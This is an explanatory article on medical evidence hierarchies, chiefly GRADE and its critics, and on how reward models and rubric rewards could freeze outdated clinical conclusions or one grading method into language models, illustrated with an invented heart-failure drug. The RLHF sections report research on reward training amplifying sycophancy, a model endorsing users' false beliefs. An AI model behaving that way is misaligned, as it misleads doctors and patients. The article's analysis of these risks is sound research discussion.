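# Evidence hierarchies in medicine and the risk that reward models freeze them

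## What does it mean to reward a model for grading evidence?

Evidence-based medicine (EBM), a movement named in the early 1990s, aims to base clinical decisions on systematically appraised research, above all clinical studies. Its best-known tool is the evidence hierarchy, which ranks types of study by how far doctors should trust their results. A Canadian task force on routine health checks published an early hierarchy in 1979, with randomised trials at the top and the opinions of respected authorities at the bottom. Methodologists have since proposed more than 80 hierarchies. GRADE, the most widely adopted system, sorts the evidence for each outcome of a treatment into four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low.

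Language models now answer medical questions, and developers shape the answers by rewarding some and marking down others during training. Rewarding agreement with current clinical opinion tends to produce a model that repeats that opinion, including its mistakes. Developers could instead reward the model for grading the evidence well, whatever doctors currently believe. But people who study medical evidence disagree about how to grade it. Critics of the GRADE system, including researchers in the EBM+ programme, argue that it undervalues observational studies and knowledge of how treatments work.

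### Three kinds of evidence about one drug

Suppose a doctor asks whether adults with heart failure should take zelvarin, an invented drug, to stay out of hospital.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to treatments at random, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start. Zelvarin has had one such trial. Within a year, 30 of the 150 patients on the drug went into hospital, against 36 of the 150 on a dummy pill. That is a sixth fewer, but with numbers this small the 95% confidence interval runs from a 46% cut to a 28% rise.

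In an observational study, researchers compare people whose treatment they did not assign. One team examined the health records of 40,000 people with heart failure and found 30% fewer hospital admissions among those prescribed zelvarin. Findings from routinely collected data like this are called real-world evidence. The estimate is far more precise than the trial's. But doctors may have avoided giving the drug to their frailest patients, who were likely to be admitted anyway. In that case, the difference reflects which patients were prescribed the drug and is weak evidence of the drug's effect.

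Evidence of mechanisms is evidence about how a cause produces its effect. For example, in heart failure, hormones make the kidneys retain salt and water, and the extra fluid puts patients in hospital. In the laboratory, the drug zelvarin blocks one of those hormones, so it ought to help, unless the body compensates in another way.

Traditional hierarchies place the trial highest, the health records lower and the laboratory work at or near the bottom. The 2009 levels of evidence from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, for example, put conclusions from physiology or bench research on the fifth and lowest level, alongside expert opinion that has not been critically appraised. For zelvarin, the conclusion largely depends on the ranking. A doctor who counts only the trial will conclude that nobody knows whether the drug works, but one who also counts the health records and laboratory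 work may well conclude that it probably does.

### How a reward model picks up a preference

A reward model is a language model that developers have refitted to output a single number, a score for an answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual recipe. People read a question with two answers, A and B, and pick the better one. The developers then fit the scores, written r(A) and r(B), so that the gap between them predicts the pick:

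P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two options have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being picked, and if the gap is wide, the higher-scored option is almost certain to be picked. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the raters' actual picks as probable as possible.

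Suppose two answers about zelvarin differ only in one sentence, which treats the laboratory findings as no support in answer A and as some support in answer B. If 80 of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards satisfies sigmoid(gap) = 0.8, so the gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The gap would be the same whether the 80 raters had excellent reasons or had all taken the same course in critical appraisal. If the same preference runs through thousands of comparisons, the reward model can learn to reward dismissing laboratory evidence in general, even for drugs that no rater considered.

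The developers next train the answering model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the ideal result of this training in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training. With only answers A and B to choose between, training therefore multiplies the odds of A by 4^β. A model that began indifferent gives answer A 80% of the time at β = 1, which matches the share of raters who preferred A, but 94% at β = 2 and 98% at β = 3.

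The effect of training also depends on how often the model gave an answer beforehand. If it originally gave answer A only 1% of the time, training at β = 1 raises that to about 4%, which fits Shapira and colleagues' observation that a model already settled in its answers changes little. They study sycophancy, the habit of endorsing a user's belief even when it is false, but their central theorem covers any measurable trait of an answer. Training makes the trait more common when it goes together with high reward among the model's original answers.

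Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that, without the penalty, a model that maximises reward gives the majority's answer every time, even when the majority is only 51% and the gap in reward is about 0.04. They call the extreme case preference collapse. Always giving the majority's answer is worse on a disputed question of method than on a matter of taste, because the minority may turn out to be right.

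### Rubric rewards

A rubric reward replaces the raters' overall impression with a written list of criteria, which a language model usually checks one by one. Lambert describes rubrics as a way to approximate checkable standards for questions without a checkable answer.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to reward a model for its answers to medical questions. A language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of some 20,000 questions, working from a reference answer. In the simplest version of their scheme, an answer's reward is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight. Essential criteria weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, later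 trained a fairly small model on the heart questions from the same collection, using a modified reward. Its accuracy on a separate test rose from 36% to 50%.

A rubric is easier to inspect than a pile of comparisons because anyone can read it and object to a line. But Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their rubrics depends on the quality of the reference answers. In one of their experiments, the trained model scored 35.9% when the rubric writer could see reference answers and 32.0% when it could not. If the reference answer repeats an outdated guideline, the rubric probably will too. Gunjal and colleagues also tried using a fixed list of generic criteria for every question, which did worse than writing a rubric for each question. A line such as "grades the evidence properly" would presumably have the same problem, since somebody would still have to decide what proper grading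 means for zelvarin and for every other case.

### The zelvarin question, labelled twice

Say that the current guideline recommends zelvarin, because the panel that wrote it found the health records and the laboratory work persuasive. A developer has three draft answers to score:

- **Confident:** offer zelvarin, because the guideline recommends it.
- **Cautious:** zelvarin may help, but the certainty is low, because the trial was too small to settle the matter and the health records may mislead.
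- **Mechanism-weighing:** offer zelvarin, with moderate certainty, because the trial was too small to settle the matter but the health records and the laboratory findings point the same way.

All three are in plain language and include a reminder to check the patient's blood pressure.

One rubric rewards agreement with the guideline. Its criteria are recommending zelvarin (essential), mentioning blood pressure (important) and using plain language (optional), for a total weight of 2.0. The other rewards grading the evidence correctly, as someone loyal to the traditional hierarchy would judge it. Its criteria are rating the certainty as low (essential), explaining that the trial was too small (important), not raising the rating because of laboratory work (a pitfall to avoid) and using plain language (optional), for a total weight of 2.9.

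| Answer | Guideline rubric | Grading rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 2.0 / 2.0 = 1.00 | 1.2 / 2.9 = 0.41 |
| Cautious | 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.50 | 2.9 / 2.9 = 1.00 |
| Mechanism-weighing | 2.0 / 2.0 = 1.00 | 1.0 / 2.9 = 0.34 |

Five years later, a trial with 8,000 patients finds no fewer admissions on zelvarin, and the panel withdraws its recommendation. The guideline rubric, if nobody has rewritten it, still gives full marks for offering the drug. The cautious answer was correct when the model gave it, because the certainty of the evidence available then was low. This is the attraction of rewarding the grading. But "low" is the wrong rating now that a large trial exists, so the label stays correct only if the training question includes the studies to be graded. A new trial then makes a new question and leaves the old label unchanged.

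The guideline rubric fails through conclusion lock-in, in which a training signal keeps favouring a clinical conclusion after the reasons for it have changed. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses "lock-in" more broadly, for a loop in which models absorb people's beliefs and entrench them by repeating them back. Conclusion lock-in doesn't require this loop, because labels that nobody revisits are enough to cause it.

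A developer could leave the old labels alone and show the model the new guideline when a doctor asks, which helps but does not fully solve the problem. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, for 1,709 revisions. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but carried it fully into its advice in only 77.9%. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, kept outdated content in 3.0% of its answers when the revision only added a recommendation, and in 10.7% when it changed a recommendation's strength or certainty, as regrading the evidence would likely do. Zeng and colleagues tested finished models and trained none of them on a reward, so their results do not show whether reward labels cause these failures.

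Outdated advice can also be hard to spot. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that confidently justify outdated recommendations with evidence that was valid under earlier clinical standards. A doctor who reads a confident answer about zelvarin that cites health records has little reason to suspect that the advice is out of date.

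### The objection

The mechanism-weighing answer in the bottom row of the table acknowledges the weakness of the trial and gives its reasons, yet under the grading rubric it earns less than the confident answer, which grades no evidence. It would have earned the same low mark if the large trial had found a benefit, or if the drug had been one whose mechanism researchers had confirmed in patients, link by link. The mark looks deserved in this story because zelvarin turned out to be useless.

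The criterion about laboratory work applies to any drug, not just zelvarin. It states one side's position in a live dispute about evidence, and a developer who uses it across the whole training set settles that dispute for every drug the model will discuss. This is the main objection to rewarding a grading method. The critic argues that the reward still gives authority to current opinion, but about evidence instead of drugs. The danger is method lock-in, in which a training signal keeps favouring one way of appraising evidence, whatever is later learned about that method.

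A defender of the grading rubric can reply that some method stands behind every label, including the guideline panel's, and that a written rule can at least be challenged. Both points seem right, but someone still has to notice that the rule is wrong, and an error in the rubric is harder to detect than an error in a single label. One large trial was enough to show that the guideline label for zelvarin was wrong. To show that laboratory evidence deserves more weight than the rubric allows, researchers would have to compare, across many treatments, what each kind of evidence suggested early on with what better studies found later.

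## How does GRADE rate evidence, and are its rules arbitrary?

The grading rubric in the zelvarin example ranked evidence only by type, much as many early hierarchies did. GRADE developed from those hierarchies, but study type sets only the starting rating, which raters then lower or raise for stated reasons. Critics dispute the starting rating, the reasons for changing it and the size of the changes.

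### From ranked lists to GRADE

Blunt (2015), in *Hierarchies of Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine*, traces the first hierarchy to the Canadian task force's 1979 list. David Sackett, a doctor who later helped to found EBM, published his own version in 1986, and many other hierarchies followed. In the first edition of their textbook, Sackett and his colleagues told doctors to stop reading any study without randomisation and go on to the next article.

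EBM's promoters also began drawing the ranking as a pyramid, usually with reviews of randomised trials at the top. Blunt, in *Philosophy of Medicine*, calls this a backward step in the appraisal of evidence and asks whether a pyramid adds anything to a plain list. If anything, the pyramid is misleading, because it suggests that anything in a higher layer beats everything below it.

The lists also disagreed with one another. *On the Meaning of Medical Evidence Hierarchies* (Jerkert, 2021) compares two of them. Oxford's 2011 list has reviews of randomised trials at the top, then single trials together with observational studies that found a dramatic effect, and reasoning from mechanisms at the bottom. A 2015 list by Gordon Guyatt, a methodologist at McMaster University in Canada, and his colleagues starts with trials in one patient, who switches between treatments in random order, and ends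 with clinical experience. Jerkert attributes the difference at the top to the question being asked, since a trial in one patient is excellent evidence about that patient but poor evidence about how patients respond on average.

The GRADE working group, in which Guyatt is a leading figure, formed in 2000 to replace the competing systems with one. By 2021 more than 100 organisations had said they relied on its guidance. Jerkert notes that the group's main series of papers, from 2011 to 2013, never uses the phrase "evidence hierarchy". GRADE still ranks evidence in two levels, with randomised trials above observational studies.

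### The rating procedure

Each GRADE rating covers one outcome. The same trials can support high certainty about deaths and lower certainty about quality of life, because researchers can usually find out who has died but lose touch with some survivors before asking about their quality of life.

The rater first decides which claim about the effect to rate. Since 2017, GRADE has defined certainty of evidence as certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a chosen range. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains how to choose. The rater can set the threshold at zero, to rate how certain it is that the drug has any effect, or at the smallest benefit that patients would think worth having.

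Under GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating and evidence from observational studies starts with a low one. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews and uses GRADE in them, lists five reasons to lower a rating and three to raise one.

| Reason | What the rater asks | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Could flaws in the studies, such as missing patients, have distorted the result? | Down |
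| Inconsistency | Do the studies disagree by more than chance would explain? | Down |
| Indirectness | Do the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question? | Down |
| Imprecision | Does the confidence interval cross the threshold, or is the sample too small? | Down |
| Publication bias | Have unfavourable studies probably gone unpublished? | Down |
| Large effect | Does the treatment at least double or halve the risk? | Up |
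| Dose-response | Does more of the treatment bring more of the effect? | Up |
| Opposing confounding | Would the remaining differences between the groups have hidden the effect instead of creating it? | Up |

The reasons to rate up exist mainly for observational studies. Publication bias, one of the reasons to rate down, can be severe, though raters have to guess at studies that nobody can see. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, cite 74 antidepressant trials on file at the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they had been positive.

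According to *Assessing certainty of evidence*, a guide from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), each reason usually moves the rating by one or two levels, and the lowest rating is very low. High certainty means the raters are very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate. Moderate means the true effect is probably close to the estimate, low means it may be substantially different, and very low means it is probably substantially different.

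GRADE rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. Under *Core GRADE 7*, panels make a strong recommendation when the desirable consequences of a treatment clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional recommendation when the balance is less clear. A panel can be highly certain that a drug shortens a cold by half a day and still recommend it only conditionally, because many patients would rather have the longer cold than the side effects. Low certainty usually makes a recommendation conditional too, though a panel may still make a strong recommendation when patients will otherwise die.

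### Two ratings, worked through

GRADE users can send questions to Guyatt, and Clarity Research publishes his replies on its *Core GRADE* page. One reader asked about two large, well-conducted trials with a total of 2,950 patients. The treatment cut deaths by 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 25% cut to a 13% rise.

Now suppose that one of the trials lost track of many of its patients and carries 70% of the weight in the combined result. The evidence starts at high. Guyatt and Wang suggest rating down for bias when flawed studies dominate, which might mean carrying more than 65% of the weight, so the rating drops to moderate. Raters always take off at least one level for imprecision when the confidence interval includes zero effect, as it does here, so the rating drops again to low.

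The reply leaves it to the rater's judgement whether to take off a second level for imprecision, which would make the final rating very low. It advises raters to decide which final rating suits the evidence as a whole and, if low seems right, to rate down for imprecision only once. For the original trials, without the bias, it tentatively recommends rating down twice, because a possible 13% rise in deaths is too serious for a conclusion worded with "probably". That also gives a rating of low, so the sound trials and the flawed ones can end up with the same rating.

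GRADE can also raise the rating of evidence from observational studies, which starts at low. A relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 is a reason to consider raising it one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 is a reason to consider raising it two. Guyatt and Wang give the example of a review of studies on how babies sleep. The odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs (confidence interval 2.98 to 6.68). For an event this rare, the odds ratio is nearly the same as the relative risk. The whole interval is above 2 and the estimate is below 5, so the rating rises one level, to moderate.

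The rule is meant to guard against confounding, in which some other difference between the groups produces the result. A little arithmetic shows why size matters. Suppose that sleeping position has no effect, but a hidden factor multiplies the risk of death by R. If a share p₁ of front sleepers and a share p₀ of back sleepers have the factor, the studies will show a false relative risk of

(1 + p₁(R − 1)) / (1 + p₀(R − 1))

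However dangerous the factor is, the risk ratio it produces can't exceed p₁/p₀. To produce a ratio of 4.46, it would have to be more than 4.46 times as common among front sleepers as among back sleepers. If 60% of front sleepers and 10% of back sleepers had it, it would still have to multiply the risk more than 23 times. Researchers would probably have noticed such a factor.

The health records for zelvarin showed 30% fewer admissions, a relative risk of 0.70. Suppose that frail patients are three times as likely as others to be admitted to hospital, and that they make up 20% of those on the drug and 50% of those not on it. With R = 3, the formula gives 1.4/2.0, or exactly 0.70. Ordinary caution about prescribing to frail patients could account for the entire result, so the records stay at low. The trial starts at high, but GRADE would probably rate it down two levels for its very wide confidence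 interval. The laboratory finding doesn't fit any of the reasons to rate up. The overall GRADE rating for zelvarin is therefore low, the same as under the grading rubric.

### Where should observational studies start?

The GRADE developers have changed the rules several times. The change that has caused the most confusion, to the starting rating, came with ROBINS-I (Risk Of Bias In Non-randomised Studies of Interventions). Assessors use this tool to compare an observational study to an imaginary randomised trial of the same treatment. In the current version, they answer between three and eleven questions on each of seven kinds of bias, then judge the risk to be low, moderate, serious or critical.

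Confounding is one of the seven kinds of bias that ROBINS-I assesses. A rater who starts observational studies at low certainty because of possible confounding, and then marks them down again after finding confounding with ROBINS-I, counts the same weakness twice. An article in the working group's series *GRADE Guidelines* explains how to use ROBINS-I within GRADE, with the aim of putting randomized trials and observational studies on a common scale for bias. Reviewers who follow this approach start observational studies at high certainty.

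A set of cohort studies, which follow treated and untreated people over time, may have serious confounding as its only problem. On the traditional route, the studies start at low and stay there. With ROBINS-I, they start at high and lose two levels for confounding, which also gives low. Guyatt and colleagues expect the two routes to agree. But a rater who mixes the routes, starting at low and then taking off two levels, rates the same studies very low.

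Reviewers apply the rule differently. A dental review, *Does immediate dentin sealing influence postoperative sensitivity*, states that evidence assessed with ROBINS-I starts at high, as does a review of Chinese health insurance, *Effectiveness of outpatient financing reform from health savings accounts to pooling scheme*. *Use of Anticoagulation Therapy in Patients With Perioperative Atrial Fibrillation* also applied ROBINS-I but started observational evidence at low. The Australian guide starts non-randomised trials at high, citing GRADE's guidance on ROBINS-I, but starts observational studies at low.

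In 2025 the BMJ published Core GRADE, a series of seven articles intended to gather the essentials in one place. In *Why Core GRADE is needed*, Guyatt (2025) argues that two decades of scattered papers had left users with guidance that was badly organised and partly out of date. Core GRADE again starts observational studies at low certainty. It keeps two of the three reasons to rate up, a large effect and a dose-response gradient, and drops opposing confounding. Teams may still use ROBINS-I, but Guyatt and Wang warn that teams often misused its first version and found it slow and hard to understand, and they suggest simpler checklists.

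Anyone who writes "applies GRADE correctly" into a rubric therefore has to specify which version of GRADE they mean. The choice makes little difference for most observational studies. It matters most when an assessor finds little confounding in a study, because with ROBINS-I that study can in principle keep a moderate or high rating without showing a large effect.

### Vague levels and arbitrary steps

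Mercuri, Baigrie and Upshur (2018), in *Going from evidence to recommendations*, object to the four levels as well as the steps between them. They use the definitions of the levels in GRADE's 2004 paper, where high certainty meant that further research was unlikely to change confidence in the estimate, and low certainty meant that it very probably would. They ask which level is enough for a doctor to use a treatment, and find no answer.

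Later changes have met part of this objection. Raters now have to name a threshold, so "moderate certainty that the drug prevents at least some admissions" is a fairly definite claim. The other part rests on the expectation that GRADE would set a minimum level of certainty for a recommendation. Its developers never intended to set one, because the right decision also depends on harms, costs and what patients want. Mercuri and colleagues reply, with some justification, that GRADE gives little help in weighing these factors against each other.

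Their more interesting argument concerns prior belief. Suppose scientists understand well how a drug works, doctors have long experience with similar drugs, and one observational study finds the expected benefit. GRADE rates this evidence low. If nobody has any idea how a second drug could work, but one large, well-run trial finds a benefit, GRADE rates the evidence high. Many people would be more confident in the first drug.

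Invented numbers show how this can be reasonable. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds that a drug works by the strength of the new evidence. A doctor who is 80% sure the first drug works starts with odds of 4 to 1. If the observational study is three times as likely to find a benefit when the drug works as when it doesn't, the odds become 12 to 1, or 92%. For the second drug, the doctor starts at 5%, or 1 to 19. Even if the trial's result is 20 times as likely when the drug works as when it doesn't, the odds only reach 20 to 19, or 51%.

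A defender of GRADE can answer that the rating describes what the studies contribute and leaves readers free to add their own priors. In the example, the trial is much stronger evidence than the observational study, 20 against 3. But this defence depends on raters keeping their own priors out of the rating, and the first reply on Clarity Research's page tells a worried reviewer that ratings should reflect the raters' "educated, thoughtful gestalts", meaning their overall impressions. According to the reply, if a rating comes out higher than the rater's intuition, the rater has applied GRADE wrongly and should look for further reasons to rate down, if necessary by three levels for imprecision alone.

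This makes GRADE hard to turn into a reward. A checker that mechanically adds and subtracts levels would give full marks to some ratings that GRADE's developers would tell a human reviewer to change.

Critics also question the size of GRADE's steps. Poor blinding and suspected unpublished studies can each lower a trial's rating by one level, although nothing shows that they weaken the evidence equally. The drop from high to moderate need not equal the drop from moderate to low. Mercuri and colleagues also find it odd that a seriously flawed trial can end up with the same rating as a good observational study. Raters can reduce these problems by taking off two levels instead of one, or by combining two minor concerns into a single step, but these adjustments rely on judgement and do not explain why the steps have the size they do.

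Some of the thresholds within the steps are conventions. Raters have to decide what makes a study flawed before they can say that flawed studies dominate. Guyatt and colleagues describe a review of stomach-bleeding prevention that counted a trial as at high risk of bias if it failed on one item, a review of red meat that required two failed items, and a review of antipsychotic drugs and fractures that required three. They consider a threshold of one or two items reasonable and a higher one questionable. They write about how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias: "We do not know the answer and are unlikely ever to know."

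The thresholds for a large effect are better justified. By the formula above, the larger the ratio, the more extreme a hidden factor has to be to produce it, and Guyatt and colleagues justify the thresholds with modelling of this sort. Mercuri and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and say that none would be high enough if hidden factors were producing the whole association, but the formula shows otherwise. The exact cutoff is a convention, since the modelling does not favour 2 over 1.8 or 2.5, but there is still a reason to have one. The modelling does not protect against several hidden factors acting together or against poor selection of patients.

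A drawback of the rule is that many useful drugs have small effects. Mercuri and colleagues cite a review of drugs for people with coronary artery disease in which only 2 of 21 reached a relative risk below 0.5. If the evidence for a drug with a small effect came only from observational studies, even large and consistent ones, GRADE would normally rate it low unless there was a dose-response gradient or confounding that would have hidden some of the effect. A defender would reply that small effects are the kind that confounding can produce, as with zelvarin. Both points are true, so a panel has to decide whether it is worse to underrate a real effect or to trust a false one.

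GRADE's developers acknowledged in the 2004 paper that it does not remove the need for judgement. Their most general defence is that it lets readers see the judgements a panel made, such as rating down for imprecision, and dispute them. Mercuri and colleagues reply that any method is transparent if its users write down their reasons. They also repeat the philosopher Miriam Solomon's remark that experts settled GRADE's hierarchy by consensus, the method that EBM had set out to replace. Still, a common list of reasons makes it easier to find the step at which two panels disagree. A later section looks at attempts to measure whether panels then agree more often.

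### What randomisation guarantees

GRADE's starting rating for randomised trials depends on what randomisation can do. The philosopher John Worrall has argued that randomisation cannot guarantee balanced groups, an objection that Mercuri and colleagues take up. Patients can differ in countless ways, and in any one trial chance will leave the groups unequal in some of them.

This is correct, and statisticians accept it. Suppose that half of all heart failure patients are frail. In a trial with 150 patients in each group, like the zelvarin trial, the share of frail patients will differ between the groups by more than 11 percentage points about one time in twenty, by chance alone. If frail patients are three times as likely to be admitted to hospital, a gap of that size could make the treatment appear to cut admissions by 10% even if it had no effect.

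The usual reply is that randomisation leaves only chance imbalances, and the confidence interval allows for those. For zelvarin the interval was far wider than 10%. Chance imbalances also shrink as trials grow. With 4,000 patients in each group, the 11-point gap would shrink to about 2 points. Any imbalance that cautious prescribing left in the health records would be just as large with four million records as with 40,000.

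So Worrall's argument refutes the claim that a randomised trial must have comparable groups, but not the more modest claim that its groups differ in a way researchers can calculate. It also doesn't rule out relying on observational studies that measure the factors that matter and adjust for them well. By starting observational studies at a low rating, GRADE in effect assumes that researchers usually miss some of those factors.

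### Other patients, and different patients

A well-run trial shows that a treatment worked for the people in the trial. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has long asked why it should work anywhere else. A drug's effect may depend on conditions in the trial, such as frequent check-ups or patients young enough to tolerate a full dose, and randomisation doesn't show which of these were necessary.

GRADE addresses Cartwright's worry by rating evidence down for indirectness. Raters compare the patients, treatments and outcomes in the studies with those in their own question, and rate down if a difference would probably change the size of the effect. For example, evidence from 60-year-olds may lose a level when the question is about 90-year-olds. A lower rating means the doctor should be less certain, but it doesn't show whether the drug will work better or worse in the older patients. Raters also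 still need some other source of knowledge to judge which differences matter.

Blunt thinks GRADE survives most earlier philosophical criticism because its ranking is conditional. He himself objects that GRADE concentrates on average effects. If a drug lowers the risk of admission from 24% to 12% in half of patients and raises it to 36% in the other half, a huge trial will find no average effect, and GRADE may well rate that finding high.

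Core GRADE has a procedure for such cases. Raters should ask beforehand whether the effect might differ between groups, such as older and younger patients, test the idea, and rate the groups separately if the difference proves credible. But according to the replies on Clarity Research's page, real differences in relative effect are much rarer than differences in patients' starting risk, and raters should drop any hypothesis that lacks a "compelling biological rationale" predicting which group will benefit more. If nobody has guessed which patients are being harmed, raters will apply the average effect to everyone. Blunt's objection thus applies mainly to differences that nobody predicted, which are hard to find by any method.

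### Mechanisms without a rule

The demand for a biological rationale is odd because GRADE's list of reasons never mentions biology. Perillat and Mercuri (2022) argue in *Clinical recommendations* that GRADE users seem unable to avoid reasoning about mechanisms, although the guidance hardly discusses how.

Raters need to know how diseases and treatments work to apply Core GRADE. For example, when doctors in a trial know who is receiving the drug, Guyatt and colleagues would probably rate the trial down in heart failure, where doctors have many other powerful drugs that they might give more freely to one group. They would probably not rate it down in multiple sclerosis, where few additional treatments are potent and none has been shown to affect deaths. Raters also need causal knowledge to judge dose-response patterns. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic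 cancer, but the real cause was smoking, since heavy smokers also drank more coffee. Guyatt and colleagues tell raters not to rate up if they suspect that another factor explains the pattern in this way, and raters need to know about possible causes to suspect one.

A defender can fairly say that this is ordinary expert judgement, which a careful panel will record next to the rating. Perillat and Mercuri want little more than for the guidance to state this. But GRADE treats mechanisms unevenly. They can affect how far a rater trusts a clinical study, and they can cancel a reason to rate up, but the laboratory finding about zelvarin has no official way to raise a rating by itself, as it would under EBM+. The zelvarin rubric followed GRADE in that respect, though a rubric that penalised every appeal to mechanisms would be stricter than GRADE.

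### What "higher" could mean

Some of the quarrel over hierarchies comes from leaving the word "higher" undefined. Jerkert considers four meanings:

- Every randomised trial beats every observational study.
- A trial beats an observational study that is like it in every other respect.
- A trial typically provides stronger evidence.
- A trial is stronger when both kinds of study are as good as they can be.

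Critics often attack the claim that every randomised trial is stronger than every observational study, and old advice such as Sackett's gives them reason to. Jerkert thinks the advice may suit a doctor who has a few minutes to find an answer, but not a panel with months to read everything. GRADE doesn't make this claim, since rating evidence up or down can reverse the order. Jerkert also thinks it makes little sense to compare the two kinds of study with everything else equal, because real ones differ in much besides randomisation, including the patients they admit. He concludes that GRADE seems to assume that trials are typically stronger, though it never states this in its papers.

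The philosopher Jacob Stegenga would give up hierarchies altogether. Jerkert is less hostile but still finds them rather unhelpful for combining evidence. A ranking of what is typical might become useless once details of the specific case are known. A doctor who knows only that a patient is 80 may guess at poor kidney function, but the guess is no longer useful once the blood test results arrive. Similarly, a rater who has examined an observational study in detail might seem to have no further use for the fact that such studies are typically weak.

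GRADE's developers answer that the type of study is still informative after the rater has read the paper. Differences between the groups can persist after every adjustment, and reading the paper won't reveal them because nobody measured them. Guyatt and colleagues apply this reasoning consistently, since they ignore the ranking where hidden differences can't matter. For example, they accept a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, with no comparison group, as evidence on bleeding and perforation that is as free of bias as a rigorous trial, because people who have not had a colonoscopy hardly ever suffer either within a given month.

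For most treatments, hidden differences between the groups being compared can matter. GRADE is then justified in starting observational studies two levels below randomised trials only if those differences distort observational results often enough and by a large enough amount. Researchers can't work out how often this happens from the meaning of randomisation, so they have to compare observational studies with trials of the same treatments.

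## How far do observational studies agree with randomised trials?

Researchers have compared thousands of observational studies with trials of the same treatments. On average the two kinds of study give nearly the same answer, but they often differ on individual questions. Much of the difference seems to depend on how researchers set up the observational study.

### Confounding and selection bias

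In the health records, confounding made zelvarin look better than it was, because frail patients were less likely to get the drug and more likely to be admitted to hospital. Confounding can also make a new drug look harmful if doctors save it for their sickest patients.

Researchers can adjust for anything they have recorded. They often use a propensity score, a patient's estimated probability of getting the drug given age, diagnoses, earlier prescriptions and so on. They then compare treated and untreated patients with similar scores. This doesn't adjust for unrecorded differences, and insurance records contain little information about income or how well someone walks.

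Selection bias comes from who enters the comparison and when the counting starts. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients who leave hospital with heart failure, 100 die in the first six months. Half of the 900 survivors then start a drug that has no effect, and 45 people die in each half over the next six months. A careless analyst who sorts the patients by whether they ever took the drug, and counts deaths from the day they left hospital, will find 45 deaths among 450 users (10%) and 145 among 550 non-users (26%). The relative risk is 0.38 even though the drug does nothing, which is well below 0.5, the threshold at which GRADE raters consider raising a rating.

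Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because the users had to survive six months to be counted as users. Following both groups only from month six removes the bias. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, cite a review that found immortal time bias in 57% of the observational studies it examined.

### Copying a trial that nobody ran

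Target trial emulation is a way to avoid such mistakes. The researchers first write the protocol of the randomised trial they would have run, then copy each part of it in existing data. For zelvarin the plan might look like this:

| Part of the protocol | The imagined trial | The copy in health records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults with heart failure who have never taken either drug | The same, using only entries made before follow-up starts |
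| Treatment strategies | Start zelvarin, or start an older drug | A first prescription for one or the other |
| Assignment | By chance | By the doctor, with adjustment for recorded differences |
| Start of follow-up | The day of randomisation | The day of that first prescription, in both groups |
| Outcome | Hospital admission within a year | Admissions in the hospital records |
| Analysis | Compare the groups as assigned | Compare the groups by the drug they started |

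The emulation compares zelvarin with an older heart drug because people who start any heart drug have seen a doctor and agreed to treatment, so they resemble zelvarin's users more than untreated people do. Random assignment is the only part of the trial that the emulation cannot truly copy. It therefore deals with errors of timing and selection but leaves any confounding by factors that the records don't capture.

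Timing errors alone can greatly change an observational study's results. Wang and colleagues describe a Swedish study that emulated IDEAL, a trial of early versus late kidney dialysis. The Swedish study found hazard ratios for death of 0.96 to 0.97, in line with the trial. (A hazard ratio compares event rates in two groups and is interpreted much like a relative risk.) Traditional analyses with timing errors reversed the association.

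### Hormone therapy and the heart

Menopausal hormone therapy is the standard cautionary example about observational evidence. In the 1980s and 1990s several large observational studies, including the Nurses' Health Study in the United States, found much less coronary heart disease among women who took hormones after the menopause. Many doctors came to believe the pills protected the heart. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a set of large American trials, stopped its test of combined oestrogen and progestin early. The women on hormones had somewhat more heart disease than those on placebo.

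Confounding probably explains part of the disagreement, since women who took hormones tended to be healthier and better off. Later reanalyses traced much of the rest to timing. The trial followed women from their first pill, and the extra heart disease came early. In the observational studies, many women had already taken hormones for years when follow-up began, so those whom the pills had harmed quickly were not included. Epidemiologists call this depletion of susceptibles.

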